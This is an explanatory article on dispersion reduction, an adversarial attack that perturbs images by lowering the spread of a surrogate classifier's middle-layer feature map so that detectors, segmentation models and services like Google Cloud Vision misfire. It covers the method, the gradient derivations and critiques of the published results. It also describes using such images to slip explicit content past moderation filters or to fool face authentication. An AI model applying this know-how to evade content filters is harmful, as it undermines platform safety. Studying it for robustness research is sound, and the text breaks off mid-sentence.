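# Dispersion reduction: adversarial images made by flattening a classifier's intermediate feature map

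## Feature maps, surrogate models and attacks that cross tasks

Dispersion reduction slightly alters an image to cause errors in computer vision models. An attacker computes the alteration on a public image classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole image, by making the numbers in one of the classifier's middle layers more alike. The attacker then feeds the altered image to other models, including models built for other tasks, such as locating objects or reading text.

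Jia, Lu and colleagues introduced dispersion reduction in a May 2019 preprint, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, and tested it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. Lu, Jia and colleagues added a mathematical argument and tests on public models in a longer paper, *Enhancing Cross-Task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. They posted a preprint under the same title in November 2019 and published the paper at the 2020 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR).

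### From pixels to feature maps

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer, a filter (a small block of learned weights, often three by three pixels) moves across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a grid of results called a channel, and the channels from the layer's many filters together form its feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to that feature map, and between some layers the network shrinks the grid.

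VGG-16, a classifier from 2014 and one of the usual surrogate models for this attack, takes an input of 224 by 224 pixels. Its seventh convolutional layer, conv3-3, outputs 256 channels of 56 by 56 positions, or about 800,000 numbers. Its last convolutional layer outputs 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions. A few final layers turn those numbers into one score for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

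Developers usually build other vision models from a trained classifier. They keep its feature-extracting layers as a backbone and add new final layers, called the head. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes common designs for detectors and segmentation models. An object detector generates many candidate boxes, classifies the contents of each and discards duplicates. A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, scores the classes on a coarse grid and then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Developers usually train the backbone further along with the new head, so two models built from the same classifier end up with similar but not identical backbones.

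### How researchers score detectors and segmentation models

The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps a human-drawn box sufficiently, often by at least half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and a detector returns three "dog" boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision, the fraction of boxes so far that are correct, is 1 when the first dog is found and 0.67 when the second is found. The average of the two, 0.83, is the average precision for dogs. If, after an attack, the detector finds only one dog and ranks that box second, behind a false one, the found dog contributes 0.5 and the missed dog 0, so average precision drops to 0.25. The mAP is the mean of average precision over all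 classes, usually multiplied by 100.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the same overlap ratio, computed over the pixels of a segmentation and averaged over classes. If a cat covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as cat, 80 of them correctly, the two regions together cover 120 pixels, so the ratio for the cat class is 80/120, or about 0.67. With both measures, a lower score after an attack means a stronger attack.

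Both also require human labels, and sometimes no suitable ones exist. Google Cloud Vision, for example, uses labels that do not match those in the research datasets. Jia and colleagues therefore treated the service's output on the unaltered image as the correct answer, so the score before any attack is always 100%. If an attack changes the top label on 60 of 100 images, the relative accuracy is 40%. Lu and colleagues did much the same for detection and segmentation on ImageNet, where many images lack boxes and pixel labels. A relative score measures change rather than error, so an attack that happens to turn a wrong label into the right one still counts as a success.

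### Adversarial examples and the ordinary attack

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for a barely visible change that raises a network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could mislead a second network trained on a different subset of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds, in its summary of that work, that the same images often mislead classifiers with different architectures.

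This carrying-over, known as transfer, lets an attacker attack a target model without seeing its internals. The attacker computes the alteration on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and then presents the altered image to the target. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to any pixel value. The dispersion reduction papers set ε to 16, so a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116.

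The ordinary attack works on the classifier's loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies only on gradients. With x for the original image, x_t for the image after t steps, y for the correct label and J for the loss, each step is

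$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇J shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step size α. The clip function then pulls back any value that differs from the original by more than ε. With α = 1, ε = 16 and 20 steps, a value that moved the same way every time would change by 20 without clipping, but clipping limits the change to 16. PGD usually starts from a random point within ε of the original, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes.

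Adversarial images made with repeated steps fool the surrogate far more often than they fool other networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the gap in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 15. Images made by plain repeated steps on the classifier Inception-v3 misled it 99.9% of the time, but misled its close relative Inception-v4 only 14.8% of the time. A single large step did worse on Inception-v3 (64.6%) and better on Inception-v4 (23.5%). They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the repeated steps exploit peculiarities of one network's weights that other networks lack.

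Three refinements of the repeated-step attack try to reduce this overfitting, and the dispersion reduction papers use them as comparisons:

- MI-FGSM, from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, accumulates the gradients of earlier steps, which steadies the direction of the update.
- DIM, from Xie and colleagues, keeps the momentum and, with a set probability at each step, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient.
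- TI-DIM, from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, also blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel, a cheap stand-in for averaging over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

In the Inception test, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 to 36.6%, and momentum with random resizing raised it to 63.9%. But according to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing can hurt transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, one that already resists such attacks.

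### From class labels to shared layers

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts transfer attacks by the component they modify. Momentum changes the gradient update, while resizing and shifting change the input. None of these techniques changes the loss, so MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, which use them, still push the image away from one class label.

The goal of changing an image's label suits a classifier, which makes one decision per image, but a detector makes hundreds. Xie and colleagues counted around 300 candidate boxes per image at the usual setting of a common detector, and they point out that an altered image can produce a new set of boxes which the detector still classifies correctly. A segmentation model makes a decision at every pixel, and a text reader outputs a string of characters, which has no relation to a label such as "barn owl".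 The gradient of a classification loss also runs back through the surrogate's final layers, which a detector or text reader does not have. The attack may therefore use part of its perturbation budget to cross a class boundary that does not exist in the target. The attacker also needs a correct label to start from, and one is not always available. Label-based attacks still lowered detectors' scores considerably in the CVPR paper's comparisons, so the argument is only that they waste effort when used against other tasks.

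An attack on a middle layer doesn't use the label, but it can transfer only if the target model computes similar features. The usual grounds for expecting this come from *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). Networks trained on images almost always learn filters for edges and blobs of colour in their first layer, whatever the training objective. The last layer is specific to its task, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) describes the test for finding where this happens. Researchers copy the first n layers of a network trained on task A into a new network, freeze them, and train the remaining layers on task B. If the new network does as well on B as the old one did on A, the copied layers are general. The 2018 paper reports that this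 test confirmed that the first layer is general and revealed that the second is too.

Dispersion reduction targets a deeper layer than that, the seventh convolutional layer in VGG-16, so this evidence does not settle the matter. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that vision models share low-level features. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) makes a related proposal that gives a reason to prefer middle layers. Early layers are still building a representation of the data, and late layers adapt it to the peculiarities of one model, so the best layer to attack should be near the transition between the two.

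The common practice of reusing backbones supports this more directly. In 2017 Xie and colleagues made adversarial examples on a segmentation model and tested them on a detector, both with VGG backbones. The detector's mAP fell from 68.88 to 56.33. Examples made on another detector with a different backbone lowered it only to 66.63. In that comparison, a shared backbone mattered more than a shared task. The result also suggests a limit, because an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot count on a matching backbone.

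### One image, several checks

Content filtering is one practical reason an attack may need to work across tasks. Jia and colleagues describe underground businesses that embed web addresses in pornographic images for advertising or phishing. A platform can run a text reader to find suspicious addresses and a separate detector to find explicit content, and block a post if either one flags it. Face authentication similarly combines a recognition model that matches the face with a liveness detector that rejects a photograph held up to the camera. To get past such a system, a single altered image has to mislead every model in it, and the attacker may not know which models it uses.

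The attacker in this setting also cannot query the system. Many other attacks use queries to train a surrogate on the target's outputs or to estimate its gradient. Zhao and colleagues note that an attack without queries also gives the target no chance to flag the attacker's probing. The attacker is left with classifiers that anyone can download, and Lu and colleagues used VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. Their experiments do not reproduce the whole scenario, because they scored each target model separately and tested Google's text reader and its explicit-content detector on different sets of pictures. The results therefore do not show how often one image gets past both.

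Lu and colleagues call their work the first to study cross-task attacks. The 2017 measurements on segmentation models and detectors already qualify that claim, and a 2018 paper by Naseer, Khan and colleagues, *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, is a closer precedent. It also attacked conv3-3 of VGG-16 with a budget of 16 and no labels. Its images reduced the mAP of the detector RetinaNet from 53.78 to 5.16 and the share of pixels that the segmentation model SegNet labelled correctly from 79.70% to 32.59%. The CVPR paper does not cite this work. Naseer and colleagues push the feature map as far as possible from that of the original image, in any direction, whereas dispersion reduction only makes the map's values more uniform, without reference to the original.

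## How the attack lowers the spread of a feature map

The attacker picks one layer of the surrogate model, numbered k, and searches for an altered image x′ that gives the feature map at that layer the smallest possible standard deviation. With f_k(x′) for the feature map and g for the standard deviation, Lu and colleagues pose the problem as

$$\min_{x'}\; g\big(f_k(x')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_p - x_p|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every pixel value } p$$

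The constraint is the same perturbation budget as in the ordinary attack. If the feature map has n values a₁ to aₙ with mean ā, the standard deviation is

$$g(a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

The minimum spread is zero, which the map reaches only when all n values are equal. An attack on a real photograph is unlikely to reach zero. At conv3-3 of VGG-16, the attacker would have to make 802,816 feature values equal by changing 150,528 pixel values, each by at most 16.

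Other measures of spread would fit the problem. Jia and colleagues list the variance and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, but they chose the standard deviation for its simplicity. The variance is the standard deviation squared, so any change that lowers one lowers the other. The Gini coefficient divides the spread by the mean, so halving every value in the map leaves the coefficient unchanged but halves the standard deviation.

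### One round of the attack

The search runs in rounds of five steps:

1. The attacker passes the current image through the surrogate as far as layer k and reads off the feature map.
2. They compute the standard deviation of its values.
3. They compute the gradient of that standard deviation with respect to the pixels.
4. They move the pixel values in the direction that lowers the spread.
5. They clip any pixel value that now differs from the original by more than ε.

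The first round starts from the unaltered image, without PGD's usual random offset, and each later round starts from the previous round's result. Dispersion reduction can start from the unaltered image because a photograph's feature map already has some spread to remove. An attack that pushes the feature map away from the original one, like that of Naseer and colleagues, needs some initial noise, because at the original image the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction.

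Compared with PGD, the attack replaces the classification loss J with g and goes down the gradient instead of up. The correct label y appears only in J, so the attacker no longer needs it and can use pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attack also doesn't use the surrogate's final layers. On VGG-16 it needs only seven of the thirteen convolutional layers and never computes a class score. Unlike some label-based attacks, dispersion reduction doesn't aim for a particular wrong answer, called the target class, so the attacker can't control what the target model will output instead. The attacker doesn't use or query the target model while making the image. *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, a later paper on the opposite attack, gives the entire loss for dispersion reduction as std(f_i(x)), the standard deviation of the values at layer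 i.

The published algorithm clips the adversarial image only to keep it within ε of the original. A working implementation also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, or the result is not a valid image.

### The gradient of the standard deviation

The gradient in step 3 has two parts: the effect of each feature value on the standard deviation, and the effect of each pixel on the feature values. The first has a short formula. Squaring the definition of g gives

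$$(n-1)\,g^2=\sum_{j}(a_j-\bar a)^2$$

A small increase in one value a_i changes its own deviation from the mean. It also moves the mean, which shifts all the deviations slightly, but these shifts have no net effect on the sum of squares because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Differentiating both sides therefore leaves 2(n−1)g · ∂g/∂a_i = 2(a_i − ā), or

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}=\frac{a_i-\bar a}{(n-1)\,g(a)}$$

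The gradient is positive for values above the mean and negative for values below it, so a step against the gradient lowers the high values and raises the low ones, each in proportion to its distance from the mean.

For example, a feature map with the four values (4, 1, 0, 3) has a mean of 2 and deviations of 2, −1, −2 and 1. The squared deviations add up to 10, so the standard deviation is √(10/3), or about 1.83. The formula gives a gradient of about (0.37, −0.18, −0.37, 0.18). Subtracting any multiple of this gradient scales all four deviations by the same factor. Subtracting 2.74 times the gradient halves them, which gives the values (3, 1.5, 1, 2.5). Their mean is still 2 and their order is the same, but the standard deviation is now 0.91.

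A real attack controls only the pixels, so it cannot move the feature values this freely. It might instead find a change that scales down the whole map. Halving the four original values gives (2, 0.5, 0, 1.5), which also has a standard deviation of 0.91, but the mean drops to 1. We therefore cannot tell from a lower standard deviation alone whether the values have moved toward their old mean or been scaled down.

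The second part of the gradient links the feature values to the pixels. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x\, g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{a_i-\bar a}{(n-1)\,g(a)}\;\nabla_x\, a_i$$

where ∇ₓa_i is the response of feature value i to each pixel. One pixel influences many feature values, and raising it may bring some of them closer to the mean and push others further away. The sum adds up these effects and gives the most weight to the values furthest from the mean. Standard software computes the whole sum in one backward pass through the layers.

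After each convolution, VGG-16 sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Neither paper specifies whether the attack measures the spread before or after ReLU. If it measures the spread afterwards, a feature value that was well below zero before ReLU stays at zero when the pixels change slightly. The attack can then lower the high values directly, but it cannot raise such a zero until some other change makes the value before ReLU positive.

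The two papers also print different constants in the gradient. The formula in the preprint by Jia and colleagues matches the one derived above, but Lu and colleagues print 2(a_i − ā)/(√(n−1)·g), which is too large by a factor of 2√(n−1), or about 1,800 at conv3-3. The mistake doesn't change the direction of the step. Lu and colleagues use the formula only in their argument for why the attack should work, where it is multiplied by an unspecified constant.

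### One standard deviation for the whole map

A feature map consists of many channels, so an attacker could compute one standard deviation over all its values or a separate one for each channel. Suppose that one channel has the values (4, 4) and another has (0, 0). Each channel's standard deviation is already 0, so an attack on the separate standard deviations could not lower them further. The standard deviation over all four values is 2.31, and an attack on the whole map would lower it by weakening the filters that respond strongly to the image and strengthening those that respond weakly.

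Neither paper discusses this choice, but the formulas in both treat the feature map as one list of n numbers, which suggests a single standard deviation over all channels and positions. Anyone reproducing the attack can check this in the code that Lu, Jia and colleagues (2020) released as *Dispersion Reduction Attack*, which comes with an example notebook and the test images.

An experiment in the supplement to the CVPR paper fits the reading that the attack flattens the whole map. Lu and colleagues compared the standard attack, which they call pervasive, with two versions that flatten only part of the map. The selective version lowers the standard deviation among the highest 20% of the output values. The masked version lowers the standard deviation inside a box of half the map's height and width, placed over the area with the highest values. It then discards any changes to the image outside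 the area matching the box.

The tests compared the pervasive, masked and selective attacks on photographs from COCO 2017, a collection with labelled objects, using three surrogates and six target models. The pervasive attack produced the lowest score in all 18 combinations. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 was 21.2 under the pervasive attack, 21.6 under the masked one and 44.6 under the selective one. For the segmentation model DeepLabv3, the mIoU was 20.8, 21.3 and 52.7, respectively.

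The four-number example suggests why the selective version is so much weaker. Flattening only the two highest values of (4, 1, 0, 3) turns both into 3.5, which is still far above 1 and 0, so the map's standard deviation barely falls, from 1.83 to 1.78. The masked version covers high and low values within its box, so it can remove the contrast between them. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its scores were close to those of the pervasive attack, which indicates that changing about a quarter of the image can cause most of the damage. The gap between the two attacks was wider with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where YOLOv3 scored 24.8 under the pervasive attack and 29.2 under the masked one. The partial versions do, however, produce images that look more like the originals.

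### Step size and update rule

Jia and colleagues update the pixel values with Adam, an optimizer normally used to train networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. A pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign and a similar size changes by about the learning rate at every step, however large or small that gradient is. If the sign keeps flipping, the value changes much less. The preprint sets the learning rate to 0.05 and the decay rates of the two averages to 0.98 and 0.99, so the averages mostly reflect roughly the last 50 and 100 steps, respectively. The CVPR paper uses the same settings for its tests on Google Cloud Vision.

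These numbers do not fully determine the attack, because neither paper gives the number of Adam steps or the pixel scale for the learning rate of 0.05. On a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value would need about 320 steps to change by the full budget of 16. Many implementations store pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, where 0.05 corresponds to 12.75 on the larger scale, so two steps would be enough.

For the tests on public detectors and segmentation models, Lu and colleagues give a step size of 4 and 100 steps. Yet their printed algorithm subtracts the plain gradient, with no step size at all. The likeliest reading is that they took signed steps, as PGD does:

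$$x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x'_t-4\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, g(f_k(x'_t))\big)\Big)$$

They gave the same step size and number of steps to the comparison attacks, which do use the sign of the gradient. In the experiment on partial feature maps, they used a step size of 1 and 20 steps, the usual setting for PGD at this budget. The size of a plain gradient step would also depend on how strongly each surrogate's features respond to the pixels, so a step size of 4 would change the pixels by a different amount for each network.

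Each signed step moves a pixel value by 4, and the budget is 16, so a value reaches its limit after four moves in one direction. The other 96 steps can only revise which pixels go up and which go down. A pixel value that starts at 100 can end up at only nine values: 84, 88, 92 and so on up to 116. Lu and colleagues chose 100 steps over the comparison attacks' default of 20 because the longer runs lowered the detectors' scores further.

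Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) later used the same step size of 4 and 100 steps in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* to compare dispersion reduction with their own method, but they let each pixel value change by only 10. A pixel value reaches that limit after three steps in the same direction.

### Choosing the layer

In the CVPR paper, Lu and colleagues attack conv3-3 in VGG-16, conv3-8-3 in ResNet-152 and the last layer of "group A", the first set of repeated modules, in Inception-v3. They call these middle layers, but the relative depth varies. Conv3-3 is the seventh of thirteen convolutional layers in VGG-16, while conv3-8-3 is only the 34th of 152 layers in ResNet-152.

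The choice is based partly on a test in the preprint. Jia and colleagues attacked three layers in each of two surrogates, using 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, and measured the effect on two classifiers and two detectors.

| Target model | VGG-16, shallow (conv1-2) | VGG-16, middle (conv3-3) | VGG-16, deep (conv5-1) | ResNet-152, shallow (conv1) | ResNet-152, middle (conv3-8-3) | ResNet-152, deep (conv5-3-3) |
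|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, accuracy | 52.5% | 28.7% | 35.5% | 53.7% | 25.8% | 28.4% |
| DenseNet, accuracy | 29.3% | 34.6% | 44.8% | 63.1% | 34.7% | 41.5% |
| RetinaNet, mAP | 31.8 | 18.3 | 34.0 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| YOLOv3, mAP | 42.3 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 41.6 | 38.5 |

The middle layer was best in five of the eight comparisons. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the shallow layer did more damage to DenseNet than the middle layer did. With ResNet-152, the deep layer did more damage than the middle layer to both detectors, and against RetinaNet the middle layer was the weakest of the three. Jia and colleagues conclude that middle layers work better against both classifiers and detectors, but their ResNet-152 results support this only for classifiers, which matters because the attack is meant to work across tasks.

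Lu and colleagues ran a finer test on VGG-16 alone. They attacked eleven convolutional layers, from conv2-1 to conv5-3, using images from PASCAL VOC 2012, another labelled collection, and scored YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN (a second detector) and DeepLabv3 on the results. Attacking the middle layers lowered the scores most and also produced the largest drops in the attacked layer's standard deviation. They suggest that an attacker can find a good layer by measuring this drop, which requires no access to the target model. But they show this on only one surrogate. They also chose their layer partly by using scores from models and a dataset that appear again in their main comparison, which an attacker without access to the target could not do.

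They explain the smaller drop differently at the two ends of the network. They infer that in the early layers, the perturbation budget keeps the attack from lowering the spread very far. This is plausible because a value in VGG-16's conv1-2 depends on a 5 by 5 patch of pixels, whereas one in conv3-3 depends on a 40 by 40 patch, so many more small changes can add up. In the layers near the output, the standard deviation is already small, so it has little room to fall. This second point partly reflects the choice of measure, because a layer whose values are all small has a small standard deviation even if those values differ greatly in relative terms.

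Results from the opposite attack, which adds spread, cast doubt on the idea that attacks on late layers transfer poorly because those layers have little spread to remove. *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* raised the standard deviation of each convolutional layer in turn, in four classifiers, and measured how many of the images misled other classifiers. Transfer again peaked in the middle layers, and a lack of spread to remove cannot explain this when the attack adds spread. The late layers were not hard to disrupt either, since damage to the surrogate itself tended to increase with depth. The paper instead attributes the weak transfer to late features being too specific to one network, much as *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* does.

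Zhang and colleagues chose almost the same layers for their own attack, which trains a network to make the altered image's feature map less similar to the original image's. In VGG-16 they target the pooling layer directly after conv3-3, and in ResNet-152 they target the end of the same group of layers that Lu and colleagues use.

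## Why a flatter feature map should cause errors, and a test in the opposite direction

Lu and colleagues support the attack with an analogy to photographic contrast and a short calculation on a simplified network. Both imply that lowering the spread of a feature map causes the errors. In a later experiment, raising the spread worked at least as well against other models in most tests, a result that doesn't follow from either argument.

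### The analogy with image contrast

A photograph loses contrast when its light areas darken and its dark areas brighten. If it loses enough, a viewer can no longer make out the objects in it. Jia and colleagues presumed that reducing the "contrast" of a network's feature map would likewise make the subject harder for later layers to recognise. The analogy fits their use of standard deviation as the measure, because a picture's contrast is often defined as the standard deviation of its pixel brightness.

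They also describe the altered images as "feature-less". An attack that suppresses a map's high values leaves fewer detected patterns for later layers to use. Both papers illustrate this with an image attacked at conv3-3 of VGG-16. Its activations are also distorted at conv5-3, six convolutional layers later. Lu and colleagues go further, arguing that the layers after the attacked one cannot get any useful information, whatever the task.

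That is true only of a completely flat map. A photograph keeps nearly all of its detail when its contrast is halved, and an editing program can restore the contrast by stretching the brightness range. A feature map that has lost half its spread can likewise keep the order and relative spacing of its values. When (4, 1, 0, 3) becomes (3, 1.5, 1, 2.5), a later layer could in principle still recover the original pattern. Whether the model makes a mistake depends on what the later layers compute from the compressed values.

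### The linear argument

To address this, Lu and colleagues reduce a classifier to two parts. The first turns the image into n feature values, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the second computes every class score as a weighted sum of those values:

$$y = Wa,\qquad y_c = w_c\cdot a$$

Here w_c is the row of W with the weights for class c, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. This reasoning is adapted from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which explains adversarial examples by treating networks as roughly linear, so that many small changes to the inputs of a weighted sum can add up to a large change in the result.

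The argument starts from an image that the classifier gets right. The correct class c has the highest score, from which Lu and colleagues infer that w_c and a are "highly aligned", meaning that the class puts large weights on the features that are large in this image. The attack then moves the features against the gradient of the standard deviation by some amount α. With the gradient derived earlier, the correct class's score changes by

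$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

The covariance between w_c and a is positive when the class gives above-average weights to features with above-average values. The change in the correct class's score is then negative. The size of α depends on how much the pixels change and how strongly the features respond to them, so Lu and colleagues expect a large drop in networks with sensitive features. They add that y_c could be any activation that is large on natural images and useful for a task, such as a detector's evidence for a dog, so on their view the attack works regardless of the task.

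The formula in both the preprint and the CVPR paper carries over the wrong constant from their gradient, but its sign is right.

If the feature map is again (4, 1, 0, 3) and class 1 has the weights (1, 0, 0, 1), the class's score is 4 + 3 = 7 and the covariance between its weights and the features is 1. Halving the deviations from the mean requires α = 2.74, so the formula gives a drop in the score of 2.74/1.83, or 1.5. Calculating the new score directly gives 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which is also a drop of 1.5.

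The inference from a high score to a positive covariance is less secure. Any class score splits into two parts,

$$y_c=(n-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_c,a)+\bar a\,s_c$$

where s_c is the sum of the class's weights. Flattening the map removes the first part and leaves the second. A class can therefore score highly just because its weights are large overall. With the weights (1, 2, 2, 1), a class would score 9 on the same features and beat class 1, even though its covariance is −1. Flattening would raise its score, up to 12 for a completely flat map. The argument needs the covariance to be positive, and a correct answer does not guarantee that.

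It also assumes that the attacker, who controls only the pixels, can move the features straight towards their mean. If J is the matrix of responses of the features to the pixels, a small plain gradient step on the pixels changes the features by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx -\beta\,JJ^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Std}}{\partial a}$$

with β for the step size. Lu and colleagues in effect replace JJᵀ with a single number. The true matrix still guarantees that a small enough step doesn't raise the standard deviation, but it no longer guarantees that the correct class loses score. Suppose the available pixel changes mostly strengthen weak features and turn (4, 1, 0, 3) into (4, 3, 3, 4). The standard deviation falls from 1.83 to 0.58, while the score of class 1 rises from 7 to 8.

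### When a lower score changes the answer

Even if the correct class does lose score, the classifier makes a mistake only when another class overtakes it. Lu and colleagues don't work out when this happens, but their linear model makes it easy to calculate. Let the attack shrink every feature's deviation from the mean by a fraction η, so that η = 0 is the original map and η = 1 is a completely flat one. The margin of class 1 over class 2 becomes

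$$y_1'-y_2'=(1-\eta)(y_1-y_2)+\eta\,\bar a\,(s_1-s_2)$$

If the two classes have equal weight sums, the second term is zero, so the margin shrinks in proportion to the remaining spread. It keeps its sign until the map is completely flat and the scores tie. If class 2 has the larger sum and the mean feature value is positive, the second term reduces class 1's margin, and class 2 scores higher once the map is flat enough.

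The table compares class 1 with two possible rivals. Rival A has weights (0, 1, 1, 0), which add up to 2, as class 1's do. Rival B has weights (0, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5), which add up to 3.5.

| Fraction of spread removed (η) | Score of class 1 | Score of rival A | Score of rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

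Rival A never overtakes class 1, however much of the spread the attack removes. Rival B overtakes it at η = 4/7, when the attack has removed about 57% of the spread. The correct class loses the same amount of score in both cases, so the drop that Lu and colleagues derive does not determine whether the classifier's answer changes.

The linear model also predicts that if an attack made the map completely flat, with a positive mean, every photograph would get the same label, that of the class with the largest sum of weights. But a real attack stops well short of flattening the map completely, and a real classifier has many more layers between the attacked map and its output.

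### Thresholds, biases and nonlinear layers

Unlike a classifier, which has to name some class, a detector can miss an object even if the ranking of classes doesn't change. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes how single-shot detectors compute class probabilities at many points on a grid and discard the low-confidence predictions.

The comparison with rival A shows how this could happen. Suppose a detector turns the two scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which for two classes depends only on the margin. Class 1 starts with a margin of 6 and a probability of 99.8%. With half the spread gone, the margin is 3 and the probability is 95.3%. With 90% gone, the margin is 0.6 and the probability is 64.6%. A detector that keeps only boxes with at least 70% confidence would now drop the object, although class 1 still has the higher score.

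The sample images in the supplement to the CVPR paper fit this account. Lu and colleagues describe the effect on both detection and segmentation as a "vanishing attack", and they found that it was more successful on small objects than the comparison attacks were. They don't count how many errors are missing objects and how many are wrong labels.

However, mAP depends on how a detector ranks its boxes by confidence, so an equal loss of confidence on every box would leave mAP unchanged unless some boxes fell below a threshold. To lower mAP, the attack has to reduce confidence in correct boxes more than in false ones, or reduce it enough that the detector discards correct boxes.

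Biases also change the calculation. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to each weighted sum, and Lu and colleagues omit it for simplicity. Flattening the features shrinks the weighted part of the margin but doesn't change the biases. If rival A had a bias of 3 and class 1 had none, class 1 would start ahead by 7 to 4, and the two would tie at 5.5 once the attack had removed half the spread. Further flattening would put A ahead, even though the two classes have equal weight sums.

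Inside the network, biases combine with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to form thresholds. A filter in the next layer with the same weights as class 1 and a bias of −5 would output 7 − 5 = 2 on the original map. When half the spread is gone, it would output 0.5. When 70% is gone, the sum would be −0.1 and ReLU would set the output to 0, even though the map still has 30% of its spread. Later layers cannot restore what this filter would have passed on. This example supports the contrast analogy better than the linear model does, because it shows how partial flattening can destroy information.

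The same operation can also remove the evidence for competing classes, so it doesn't always help the attacker. Part of the effect also depends on biases. Without them, halving the input to a convolution, ReLU or max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small area) halves the output. In a network built only from these operations, an attack that only scaled down the whole feature map would scale down all the final scores by the same factor and leave the answer unchanged. VGG-16 has biases, so scaling can change its answer, but how much depends on the size of the biases relative to the weighted sums.

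ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 also use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each channel. In normal use, these layers apply averages recorded during training, so they don't restore the contrast of an attacked image. A layer that rescaled by the spread of the current image would undo a uniform loss of contrast.

### Flattening only part of the map

The supplement's test of partial attacks gives some evidence about which part of the flattening matters. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the selective attack, which flattens only the highest 20% of the values, was weaker even than PGD, the ordinary label-based attack, run with the same surrogate, step size and number of steps. YOLOv3 scored 44.6 mAP after the selective attack and 33.5 after PGD, and RetinaNet scored 24.6 and 14.7.

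The linear model can explain the weak result. Levelling the two highest values of (4, 1, 0, 3) to 3.5 leaves class 1's score at 7.

But the pattern does not hold for every surrogate. With Inception-v3, selective flattening brought the segmentation model DeepLabv3 down to 26.7 mIoU, close to the 25.8 of the full attack and lower than the 29.3 of the attack on a box. YOLOv3 scored 31.5 under selective flattening and 24.8 under the full attack, a much smaller gap than with VGG-16. Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the selective attack can also make the highest values more alike by pulling them all down towards the rest, which may be easier in some networks than others.

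The experiment also doesn't show whether the loss of contrast caused the errors. An attack on a fifth of the values will probably disturb the whole map less than an attack on all of them, and that smaller disturbance could explain the weaker result equally well. The supplement compares the attacks' effects on the target models but doesn't measure how much each attack changed the feature map.

### Raising the spread instead

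In *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* (2021), Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol reversed the attack. With x₀ for the unaltered image, x for the current one and f_i for the feature map at layer i, dispersion amplification (DA) minimizes

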